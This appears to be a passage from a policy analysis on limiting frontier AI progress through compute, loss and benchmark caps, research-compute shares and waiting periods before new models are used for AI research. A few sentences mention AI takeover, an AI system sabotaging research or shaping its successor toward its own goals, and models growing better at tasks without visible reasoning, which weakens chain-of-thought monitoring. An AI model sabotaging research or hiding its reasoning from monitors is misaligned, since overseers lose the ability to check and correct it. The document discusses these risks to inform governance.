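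The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the organisation added 34 benchmarks for the last of these, the Cyber ECI. A regulator could also limit scores on these indices.

Large general models have tended to score fairly similarly across fields. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports this pattern in most generations of Claude, but the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. A limit on the general score would therefore restrain most of what such models can do, and separate tests could cover the exceptions.

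The specialised indices have a weakness as limits on growth, because Epoch AI scales each of them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can show that one model has jumped ahead in cybersecurity, but not whether all models are improving faster in cybersecurity than in other fields. A regulator that wants to limit a dangerous skill would do better to test for it directly and cap the score on that test.

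AI research may be one of these hidden skills. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI systems will improve quickly at optimising AI algorithms but less at other economically valuable work. A general index could then rise slowly while AI research accelerated, and a company could stay within its limit.

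## The case for limiting research inputs instead

Limits on raw compute, pretraining loss and benchmark scores apply to the model a company trains, but don't restrict the research behind the next one. Lorica reports Anthropic's point that companies under a pretraining limit could spend the time finding better ways to train. Some researchers would therefore limit the inputs to AI research, chiefly the compute for experiments and the AI systems that help with them. Larsen and Dean argue that any proposal that slows AI down has to reduce some input or make companies use their inputs less efficiently.

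### How an algorithmic overhang builds up

Suppose a cap holds effective compute at its current level for two years, while researchers keep improving efficiency 3× a year. By the end, a company needs only a ninth of the original raw compute to train a model at the limit. It can't use the improvement to train a better model, so it has a 9× algorithmic overhang.

The unused methods can leak, or a rival can steal them. A rival outside the cap with a ninth of the company's original training compute could then match its models, and a rival with more could surpass them. If the industry lifts the cap, or the company breaks it, effective compute could rise 9× in one training run. Larsen and colleagues think progress might then return nearly to its original trend. They expect a loss limit to create slightly less overhang than a limit on general capability, because companies could keep improving their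 models through post-training.

How much a cap achieves depends on how fast companies advance after it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a company that pauses bigger training runs and later resumes them would continue at its old rate or catch up to where it would have been. At the old rate, a six-month cap delays every later capability by six months. The table shows what happens if the company instead advances three times as fast until it has caught up.

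| Month a capability would arrive without a cap | Month it arrives with a six-month cap | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 5.3 months |
| 3 | 7 | 4 months |
| 6 | 8 | 2 months |
| 9 | 9 | None |

Capabilities just beyond the cap arrive months late, while more distant ones arrive on time. The company also makes nine months of progress in three, which leaves less time to test each model. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position. He prefers pacing that can speed up or slow down depending on how well institutions are coping.

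Anthropic's own delay suggests that pausing training may achieve little. The company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days if research continued, though Lifland thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates that effect. His earlier post, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), concluded that pacing works much better if it slows software progress as well as training runs.

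A cap could even encourage the research that creates the overhang. In a discussion of *Cruxes for overhang*, a reader suggests that companies with less compute would look harder for efficient methods, some of which would also work at larger scale. The essay's author doesn't see why companies would pursue algorithmic improvements only when they couldn't scale up. Efficient methods are already valuable to a company with plenty of chips.

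### What 36 innovations cost to develop

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a strict enough compute cap might slow algorithmic progress too. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked at 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had described their training in detail. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper and, where he could, recorded the combined speed of the chips used.

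The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to develop, on one machine with eight chips. An A100 running at 40% of its rated speed could do that much computation in about four days. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no FLOP. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers didn't need full training runs to check that the results matched. Some did need large clusters for short tests.

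Among the other 27, the FLOP used for development grew 2.53× a year (95% confidence interval 1.86× to 3.38×). Hardware capacity, measured in FLOP per second, grew 2.14× a year (1.44× to 2.76×). Computing performance per dollar improved about 1.3× a year, so cheaper chips don't explain all the growth.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on either the total FLOP a developer may use over a period or the hardware it may own. A FLOP cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a hardware cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

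The caps discussed for frontier models are much looser than this. By Barnett's figures, all 36 innovations together took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of the EU's threshold for a single model. A cap of 10^25 FLOP per training run would not have blocked any of the published experiments.

But the newer innovations needed more compute. In Barnett's data, a limit of 10^22 FLOP would have allowed 24 of the 36 innovations, but only one of the eight from 2024. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP (excluding those that need almost none) and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. He thinks caps at those levels might slow progress.

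His figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and anything that closed companies developed in secret, so they understate the compute researchers used. But researchers with a small budget could run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner, so the compute used was more than the minimum needed.

The study also counts every innovation equally, although some are worth far more than others. In the small-scale experiments described earlier, the most important innovations helped more as training runs grew. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes less than 10% of the total gain to improvements that work equally well at any scale. If this is right, a cap on training runs would reduce the benefit of the most important innovations even when it didn't prevent their discovery.

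DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800 chips, which are less powerful than the H100s used for Llama 3.1 405B. Sanderson and colleagues take the model's performance as evidence that better algorithms would continue to improve models even if compute stopped growing. But they also quote DeepSeek's chief executive, who said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and never money. The restrictions evidently held the company back, even though it kept finding better methods.

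Barnett's data also predate the use of AI agents for much of AI research. Agents need compute both to run and to do experiments, so a limit on all research compute would restrict both uses. How much this would slow research depends on how well researchers and agents could manage with less compute.

### Capping the share of compute used for research

Larsen and Dean propose to limit the share of a company's compute that goes into capabilities research. The company would log and classify every job on its chips and publish the totals, which an outside auditor would check. In one example, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. The rest of the freed compute goes to safety research and to classifiers that check for misuse.

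They roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress caused by AI systems doing AI research) by one year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as the international agreement in Plan A.

The cap covers final training runs and the research behind them, including experiments, data generation and filtering, and AI agents working on any of these tasks. A company that found a more efficient training method could still use it, but the compute used to search for it would also count toward the 15%.

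If a regulator limits the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, the amount can still grow with the company's total compute. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% reduces capabilities compute by a factor of 4.4. But if total compute then grew 4.1× a year, the rate Kumar and Manning assumed for AI compute, capabilities compute would return to its original level after about a year. The regulator could lower the percentage as the company grew, or set the limit in chip-hours instead.

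Lifland and colleagues also criticize a constant share for providing most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. They argue that a slowdown would be more useful later, when progress is more dangerous and stronger AI systems can help with safety research.

Classifying research is harder than measuring compute. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety, but they admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. Suppose a company trains a model to be more honest about its mistakes, and the model gets better at programming as a result. Under their rule, that project is capabilities research. Enforcing the rule strictly could therefore discourage useful safety work, but if auditors are lenient, a company could relabel much of its ordinary research as safety.

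Lifland and colleagues, whose plan sets minimum shares of compute for customers and safety, would avoid most of this argument by having companies publish their safety work. A company that used its safety compute to improve capabilities would then have to share the results with its competitors. But a company might keep its best models and code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, making the experiments less relevant. Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with a safety minimum of around 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used it all for capabilities, and raising it once the rules work.

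Lifland and colleagues' plan also has to stop research from moving to customers. For example, an outside firm could use a company's model to generate training data and sell it back to the company. Under the plan, companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

Slowing capabilities research may also matter less than increasing safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute between capabilities, safety and customers. Moving compute from customers to safety early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% under full-speed development to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the starting risk is lower. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule he tested that also cut capabilities research.

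Gan's result conflicts with Larsen and Dean's plan, which gives most of the freed compute to customers. But his model assumes that safety research produces knowledge that reduces later risk. If safety researchers can't make good use of much more compute, or mainly need more time, slowing capabilities research becomes more important.

### Making companies wait to use a new model

Research inputs include the AI systems that do research, and a waiting period before new models can be used for research would limit how capable those systems are. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive opposes stopping or pausing AI development but calls for laws to slow it down. Under one of his proposals, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A government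 agency could extend the period. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version.

During the waiting period, research would continue with the previous model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) points out that this model is only slightly behind, which limits how much the wait slows research. The total delay can still be longer than one waiting period, because slower research postpones the next model, which then has its own wait.

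| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months to the same two milestones (Lifland); 126 days to superintelligence with a 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute | About a year to an intelligence explosion (Larsen and Dean) |

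The estimates refer to different milestones, so they are only roughly comparable. Gould and Bostock used the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so the agreement with his estimate is weak evidence that the figures are right. Lifland also generously assumes that the longer wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Amodei's rule would cover only significantly more capable models, so a company might avoid some of the delay by improving its research model in small steps.

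Lifland and colleagues suggest a much longer wait, under which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. At high levels of capability, this would slow progress more than a constant compute share would. The rule would have the largest effect if AI were speeding up research rapidly, so people who doubt this will happen should expect it to have little effect. It would also delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own goals.

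An auditor would have to decide which uses of a model count as helping with AI research. Writing training code clearly counts, but testing another model's safety might not. Lifland and colleagues would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies could exploit them.

### Limiting algorithmic research directly

Larsen and colleagues propose extending a loss limit to restrict both frontier training runs and algorithmic progress in pretraining, and have published a separate proposal for implementing this. If such a rule halved the pace of progress in the earlier example, efficiency would improve about 1.7× a year instead of 3×, and the overhang after two years would be 3× instead of 9×.

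The rule would need a broad definition of algorithmic progress. A limit that covered only network designs and optimisers would miss most of the gains that Patel and Han measured, which came from better data. Companies could move researchers into data work and keep improving their models.

Enforcement would be hard because some important experiments need little compute. An inspector who watched only large clusters could have missed the development of the transformer. Barnett thinks governments would probably have to combine compute caps with other measures, such as legal rules, to manage algorithmic progress.

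Lifland and colleagues write that a government could also target the number of human researchers or the incentives to do research. For example, it could require companies to publish all their AI research, which would give them less reason to pay for it. But publication would also give the results to everyone, including developers the rules don't cover. Lifland and colleagues think such a requirement would suit an international agreement better than a rule for American companies alone.

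### Overhangs from input limits

Limits on research inputs also create overhangs. Once a 15% cap ended, a company could move its chips back to capabilities research, and going from 15% to 66% would give it 4.4 times as much research compute almost immediately. A company under a waiting period already has a stronger model and could put it to work the day the period ended. Larsen and colleagues accept that almost every proposal for slowing AI has this problem.

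Lifland and colleagues worry most about a long international agreement, during which countries could accumulate large amounts of compute that they weren't using to improve AI. If the agreement collapsed, progress could be extremely fast. Plan A therefore includes a form of mutual deterrence in which countries could destroy each other's compute.

An overhang of chips is nevertheless easier to contain than one of ideas, because inspectors can count chips and governments can disable them, whereas a thief can copy a training method in minutes and nobody can take it back. Lifland and colleagues also argue that slowing American research would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. They put the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

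A delay can be useful even if some catch-up follows. In the earlier table, a capability due in month 3 arrives four months late, and researchers could use that time to improve monitoring or security. Larsen and colleagues add that companies might never race through the overhang if the limits last or the industry lifts them gradually.

### Combining the two kinds of limit

Limits on models and limits on research compete for political support. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training or deployment when a model poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but considers caps on research compute a more promising way to slow AI. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic would rather restrict companies' internal use of new models than reallocate their compute.

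A limit on research inputs is compatible with a cap on loss or benchmark scores. It slows the growth of the overhang behind the cap, and the cap would restrain a company that made a breakthrough with little research and trained a much stronger model without exceeding the research limit.

Different research limits can also work together. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, AI Futures Project forum post, 2026) rates compute caps as about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. Setting politics aside, it recommends using both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later. If only one is politically feasible, it recommends that one.

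## How stable the measurement is

A model that was under a legal limit last month and has not changed since should still be under the limit today. Raw FLOP meets this requirement because the number of operations in a finished training run is fixed. An effective compute figure may change even if the model does not, because it also depends on the reference recipe, the size of the runs that researchers compare, the text they test on and the date of the test.

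### Improvements that grow with the training run

Under the formula E = A × C, a better method multiplies the value of every FLOP by the same amount, whether the run is small or large. Cunningham and colleagues consider this conventional formula misspecified because most algorithmic progress so far has favoured large runs. They describe an extreme alternative model in which a better algorithm helps only if the developer has enough compute to exploit it.

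Their view rests on the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each family and fitted a curve to its best results. The transformers' loss fell faster as compute rose, so their advantage over the LSTMs depends on where one measures it:

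| Point of comparison | Compute the LSTM needs, relative to the transformer |
|---|---|
| Reducible loss of 3.4 | 7.9× |
| Reducible loss of 2.5 | 29× |
| Compute levels of 2017 | About 77× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023 | 352×, for an early transformer recipe |

The 2023 figure is an extrapolation. The 2017 figure is a little above earlier estimates of the same change, which were 60× from Ho and colleagues and 20× to 50× from Sanderson and colleagues.

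The growth follows from the exponents. If the transformer's reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−a) and the LSTM's in proportion to C^(−b), then

A is proportional to C^(a/b − 1)

If the exponents a and b are equal, A is the same at every scale. If a is 20% larger than b, A grows by a factor of about 1.6 with each tenfold increase in compute, and by a factor of about 16 over six such increases.

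Most improvements help about as much at small scale as at large scale. When the researchers removed four changes made to transformers since 2017, the scaling curve moved but kept almost the same slope. Only the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the better balance between parameters and data helped more at large scale. On a logarithmic scale, those two changes account for 88% of the estimated progress up to 2023. They still accounted for most of it when the researchers made the gap between the exponents 25% larger or smaller, though the multipliers are sensitive to that gap.

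### An old, small reference model

Suppose a regulator uses a 2012 LSTM as its fixed reference and wants the effective compute of a model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. It could save compute by comparing old and new methods in runs of about 10^16 FLOP. At that size, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates the total progress since 2012 at about 20×, so the model's effective compute would be 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The paper's extrapolated multiplier for the model's actual training compute is 3,360×, which gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 170 times as much.

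The low figure is wrong for a cap because it ignores most of what the new method achieves at full scale. The high figure is closer to the definition of effective compute, but it relies on an LSTM curve that nobody has checked near that scale.

An outdated reference can also make algorithms appear to have improved when they haven't. Suppose a recipe is 4× as compute-efficient as the reference at 10^23 FLOP, and that this multiplier doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If a developer trains one model with 10^23 FLOP and another the next year with 10^24, the multiplier rises from 4× to 8× even though the recipe is the same.

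| Reference | Effective compute, first model | Effective compute, second model | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old recipe, both years | 4 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^24 | 20× |
| The old recipe, then the developer's own first-year recipe | 4 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^24 | 10× |

The developer made its training run ten times larger and changed nothing else. A growth cap that used the old reference would count this as a twentyfold increase in effective compute.

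Scale dependence also makes a single official multiplier unfair between companies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that developers with large budgets have gained far more from new algorithms than those with small budgets. A multiplier measured at the frontier would therefore overstate the effective compute of a small company using the same published methods. The paper also suggests that some algorithms may do worse than existing ones in small runs but better in large ones. A regulator that relied on small trial runs would approve such an algorithm without seeing the gain.

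### Re-measuring every few months

Davidson argues that scale dependence causes much less trouble if companies update the comparison often. He asks whether AI systems could speed up AI progress by improving algorithms while the supply of chips stayed about the same. Estimates of past algorithmic progress would mislead on that question if much of the progress came from larger runs.

In his example, which uses invented numbers, a new design is worth 1.1× in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4× in a run of 10^25. If researchers discover the design in small runs but measure its value only after compute has grown a thousandfold, they credit the algorithm with a gain that comes largely from scale. But if companies compare each new model with the scaling curve of a recent one, as he guesses they do, compute might grow only 3× between the two, which would keep the bias small. In the earlier example of 2025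 and 2026 models, the full-size multiplier is only about 1.3 times the one at constant compute. He wants companies to publish the constant-compute figure as well, so that outsiders can see how large the difference is.

A cap uses the full-size figure, so the regulator only needs to keep the reference close to the models under review, not remove the effect of scale. Frequent updates keep it close, but the running total then depends on when they happen. In the table above, the second model has an effective compute of either 8 × 10^24 or 4 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on whether the regulator updated its reference between the two runs. A law would have to fix the update schedule in advance, or companies would argue for whichever date suited them.

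### The choice of target in image recognition

Researchers faced a related difficulty in computer vision before effective compute entered AI policy. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The compute needed had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) objected in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that this method depends heavily on the target accuracy. Across different targets, the estimated halving time ranged from 7.7 months to 0.7 months, equivalent to annual gains of about 3× and more than 140,000×.

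How important algorithms appear depends on the performance target used to measure progress. An old design can reach an easy target with a moderate amount of extra compute, so algorithms look unimportant. If the target is hard, the same design might need an almost unlimited amount, and nearly all of the improvement then seems to come from algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a target by fitting one model to many published results. They estimated that the compute requirement halved every nine months, but their 95% confidence interval ran from 4 to 25 months.

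The LSTM experiments show the same effect in language, where the multiplier is 7.9× at the easier loss and 29× at the harder one. A regulator enforcing a cap can't choose an easy target, because the target is always the performance of the newest model. If the reference is several years old, every comparison will be a hard one, where the multiplier is largest and least certain.

### Loss on different companies' text

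Changing the test text or the tokeniser can alter a model's loss even if the reference stays the same. Dividing the total error by the length of the text removes the tokeniser's effect. Bytes are a better measure of length than characters, because the byte count is well defined for any file, whatever its language or format.

Loss per byte would put every company's figures in the same unit, but companies would also have to test on the same text. OpenAI measured its published losses on its private code, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, objected that recent models train more heavily on code. Their loss on code could therefore fall faster than their loss on text in general.

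Ivanov got similar results on code, web text and miscellaneous data, which suggests that the choice of test data matters less than one might expect, provided the test is broad. Each of his three mixes combined three data sets, and losses on the mixes correlated strongly. Losses on the individual data sets also correlated, but not always as strongly. A shared test should therefore draw on several sources, and a regulator should be wary of a result from any single one.

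If all companies measured loss per byte on the same varied text, most of the present difficulty in comparing them would disappear. The remaining differences would come from how closely each company's training data happened to resemble the test text, and from details such as how much preceding text the model could see. Regulators could standardise those details, but they couldn't standardise the resemblance without dictating what companies train on. Ivanov's results don't cover deliberate manipulation, because the companies whose models he tested had no reason to prepare for his test.

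### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's losses for 13 models are the best public record of how loss changes over time. Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to these losses and got rates of 0.022 a year before February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards. Their fit leaves out OpenAI's strongest internal model.

The second rate is 7.1 times the first, but that ratio is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR now describes the recent fall as four to ten times as fast, depending on how one fits the trend.

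Improvement was also uneven in the earlier period. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, despite being nearly three years apart. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, had a lower loss, but OpenAI's main line of models began to improve again only with GPT-5.3. Averaged across the break, loss fell by about 0.06 a year, from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to 0.76 for the internal model of late 2026. This is nearly three times the earlier rate and well under half the later one.

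A regulator that had set yearly limits from the trend up to 2025 would have seen OpenAI use up seven years' allowance in one year. Whether it should have changed the limits depends on what caused the jump.

### Rival explanations for the faster fall

Part of the break could be a measurement artefact, as Ord has suggested about the shape of the whole curve. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's suggestion, but a missing correction for GPT-4o's new tokeniser could still distort the curve. That tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, so it usually splits text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If it produced 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, and the missing correction would hide about 0.05 of real progress. Counting that progress would bring the rate before 2026 closer to 0.04 a year and reduce the ratio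 between the two rates from seven to roughly four.

The tokeniser can't explain the rapid fall after February 2026 unless OpenAI changed it again. Anthropic's curve is also evidence that the fall is not purely an artefact. METR observes that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too. Anthropic used different text, so a quirk of OpenAI's codebase would not affect both curves. The change is less clear for Anthropic, partly because its loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

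Delayed scaling is a simpler explanation. gw (2026), in the forum thread *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the training of GPT-6.2 Astra or a related model. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to apply its accumulated research and then scale up in a few overlapping steps. gw doesn't claim certainty, but considers this the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

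If gw is right, the fast rate should fade once OpenAI has used up its backlog, and the average of 0.06 a year may be a better guide to the future. The next one or two generations of models should show whether the rate fades.

The explanation with the most serious consequences is that AI is speeding up AI research, since the fast rate would then continue or increase. The evidence for this comes mainly from Anthropic. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI itself caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the true share is below 50%. He uses a model in which

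software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

where labour includes work by both people and AI. If AI triples the labour and compute stays the same, progress becomes 1.8 times as fast. But a company whose researchers can suddenly run three times as many experiments has good reason to buy the chips for them. If it triples its research compute as well, progress triples, and much of the gain comes from the chips. Tadepalli takes this as a reason to regulate research compute.

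Neither METR's estimate nor Tadepalli's correction concerns OpenAI's loss directly. Delayed scaling best explains the timing of the break in OpenAI's trend, because it also explains the flat years before it. It doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss also started falling faster, so faster research, with help from AI or from more chips, probably contributed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help to separate the explanations. If the new models lie on the old scaling curve, OpenAI trained them with more compute, and if they lie below it, OpenAI found better methods. Without those FLOP figures, nobody outside the company can convert the published losses into effective compute.

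### Why benchmark indices changed pace at other times

A sudden improvement in pretraining should show up in benchmark results, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor the METR Capability Index (MCI) has a matching break in early 2026. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the MCI's method.

The indices did speed up earlier. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, which reasoning models apparently caused.

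The date of the acceleration also depends on the company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that is still updated, nostalgebraist (2024) finds that the slope of the ECI trend for OpenAI's models roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024. The slope for Anthropic's models did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning and that Anthropic got it later. That would weaken the case that coding agents caused Anthropic's acceleration.

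For OpenAI's models, the index began rising faster while loss was almost flat. More than a year later, loss began improving faster with no visible change in the index. METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible reason in a note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll describes. They think a model's benchmark results depend both on the quality reflected in its loss and on how well it uses additional output tokens, the text it writes while working on an answer. The ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so they capture both kinds of progress, and the balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

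This explains the flat years well, since OpenAI was then developing reasoning models, but it explains 2026 less well. For the index to stay on a straight line while loss fell several times faster, gains from longer reasoning would have had to slow at about the same time. That is possible, but the note doesn't establish it. METR publishes such notes with less review than its reports, and they don't necessarily represent the organisation's view. The benchmarks may instead be missing some of the improvement, as the strongest models get harder to test.

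*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post, provides some independent support. It collects evidence that models with lower loss are better at tasks they must do without writing out their reasoning. If METR's researchers are right, improvement on those tasks should have accelerated in early 2026 along with improvement in loss. OpenAI has already published how loss relates to the length of tasks its models can do this way, and draganover wants every frontier developer to do the same.

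Loss-based and ECI-based measures of effective compute differ by enough to matter for a cap. Ivanov finds that at a given loss, the ECI of open-weight reasoning models rises by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). Two models released a year apart with the same loss have the same effective compute on a loss-based measure, but at 10 to 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, an ECI-based measure would put the newer one 3 to 5 times higher.

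### The margin a legal limit would need

Even a careful measurement of effective compute has a wide margin. The earlier worked example, in which a small improvement in loss was worth 4.8× the compute, shows how the errors add up when the reference is recent and its largest run is close in size to the new model's:

| Source of error | Approximate effect on effective compute, in either direction |
|---|---|
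| Scaling exponent of 0.04 or 0.06 instead of 0.05 | 1.4× |
| Error of 0.005 in the loss | 1.3× |
| Testing at a smaller scale, in Davidson's example | 1.3× |
| All three, if they are independent | 1.7× |
| All three in the same direction | 2.4× |

A legal limit should therefore allow for an error of about 2× in either direction. With a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, a developer could be confident of complying only if its measurement was below 5 × 10^25, and a regulator could be confident of a violation only if the measurement was above 2 × 10^26. If effective compute grows 6× a year, as in the first worked example, a developer would take about nine months to cross that range. With an old, small reference, the range could span a factor of 100, and the limit would be practically unenforceable.

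An index has a similar margin of error near the frontier. The 90% interval for Fable 5 extends about 3.3 points either side of its middle, which corresponds to a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 in effective compute, before counting any uncertainty in the conversion. The intervals are wider for older reference models. Epoch AI scores LLaMA-7B at 96 (86 to 103) and LLaMA-13B at 100 (90 to 106). These intervals overlap so much that a regulator couldn't reliably work out the value of extra compute by comparing the two models.

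If a growth cap allows effective compute to at most double each year, a 2× error is as large as the whole year's allowance. Growth in effective compute is easier to measure than its level when the regulator tests the old and new models on the same text and against the same recent curve. If a developer's effective compute has exactly doubled, using an exponent of 0.04 instead of 0.05 gives a measured growth of 2.4×, and using 0.06 gives 1.8×. Adding the same error in loss as before widens the range to roughly 1.4× to 2.8×.

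*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found a similar pattern when reanalysing how long a task models can complete. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may have recruited stronger people to time the harder tasks, an untested bias that could still affect the trend.

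A limit on loss needs no scaling exponent, so its margin of error depends mostly on the test text. Suppose a model's loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 1.5. On 100,000 independent tokens, the 95% margin for the average is about ±0.009, which equals three weeks of progress at OpenAI's recent rate or five months at its earlier rate. Ten million tokens would reduce the margin to ±0.001. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real test would have to be larger, but scoring more text takes little compute compared with retraining reference models. The choice of text would then matter more than its length. Regulators could estimate the error from that choice by scoring the same models on several separate collections, then set the limit's margin at least as wide as the spread in results.

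## Which substitutes each measure counts

Raw FLOP doesn't count any gains from substitutes for compute. Effective compute, even when measured exactly, counts only those that the underlying test covers. Pretraining loss and benchmark scores cover different gains, so a model could be over the limit on one and well under it on the other.

| Source of improvement | Raw FLOP | Pretraining loss | Benchmark index |
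|---|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining algorithms | No | Yes | Yes |
| Better pretraining data | No | Yes, especially if the data resembles the test text | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts the FLOP but not the gain | No | Yes, for the skills it tests |
| Distillation from a stronger model | Usually counts only the small model's own training | Only if it happens during pretraining | Yes |
| Tools and prompting | No | No | Only if the testers use them |
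| More compute per answer | No | No | Only up to the budget in the test |

Better pretraining algorithms cause the least trouble. According to the joint article by Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers, policymakers could simply update a FLOP threshold from time to time if these algorithms were the only change. The article describes changes to the rest of the training process as a bigger concern, because researchers don't yet know how much capability each kind of compute adds or how the methods interact.

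### Equal loss and unequal scores

Kaplan's evidence that loss does not capture reinforcement learning comes from seven models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2024 and 2025. 机器之心 gives their losses and their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The last column adds the scores that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calculated on its own scale from public data.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Score from public data |
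|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 1.97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 2.22 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. The three Claude models gained 10.5 points with no visible change in loss. All seven models rank in the same order on the public scores as on AECI, so the pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's private benchmarks.

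A loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's text would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 to 15 points, that gap equals a 6× to 16× difference in effective compute. An index limit of 145 would have prohibited o3 and allowed GPT-4.5.

Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a model with a higher loss may still be capable. A cap needs an upper bound because it is meant to guarantee that no permitted model is too capable.

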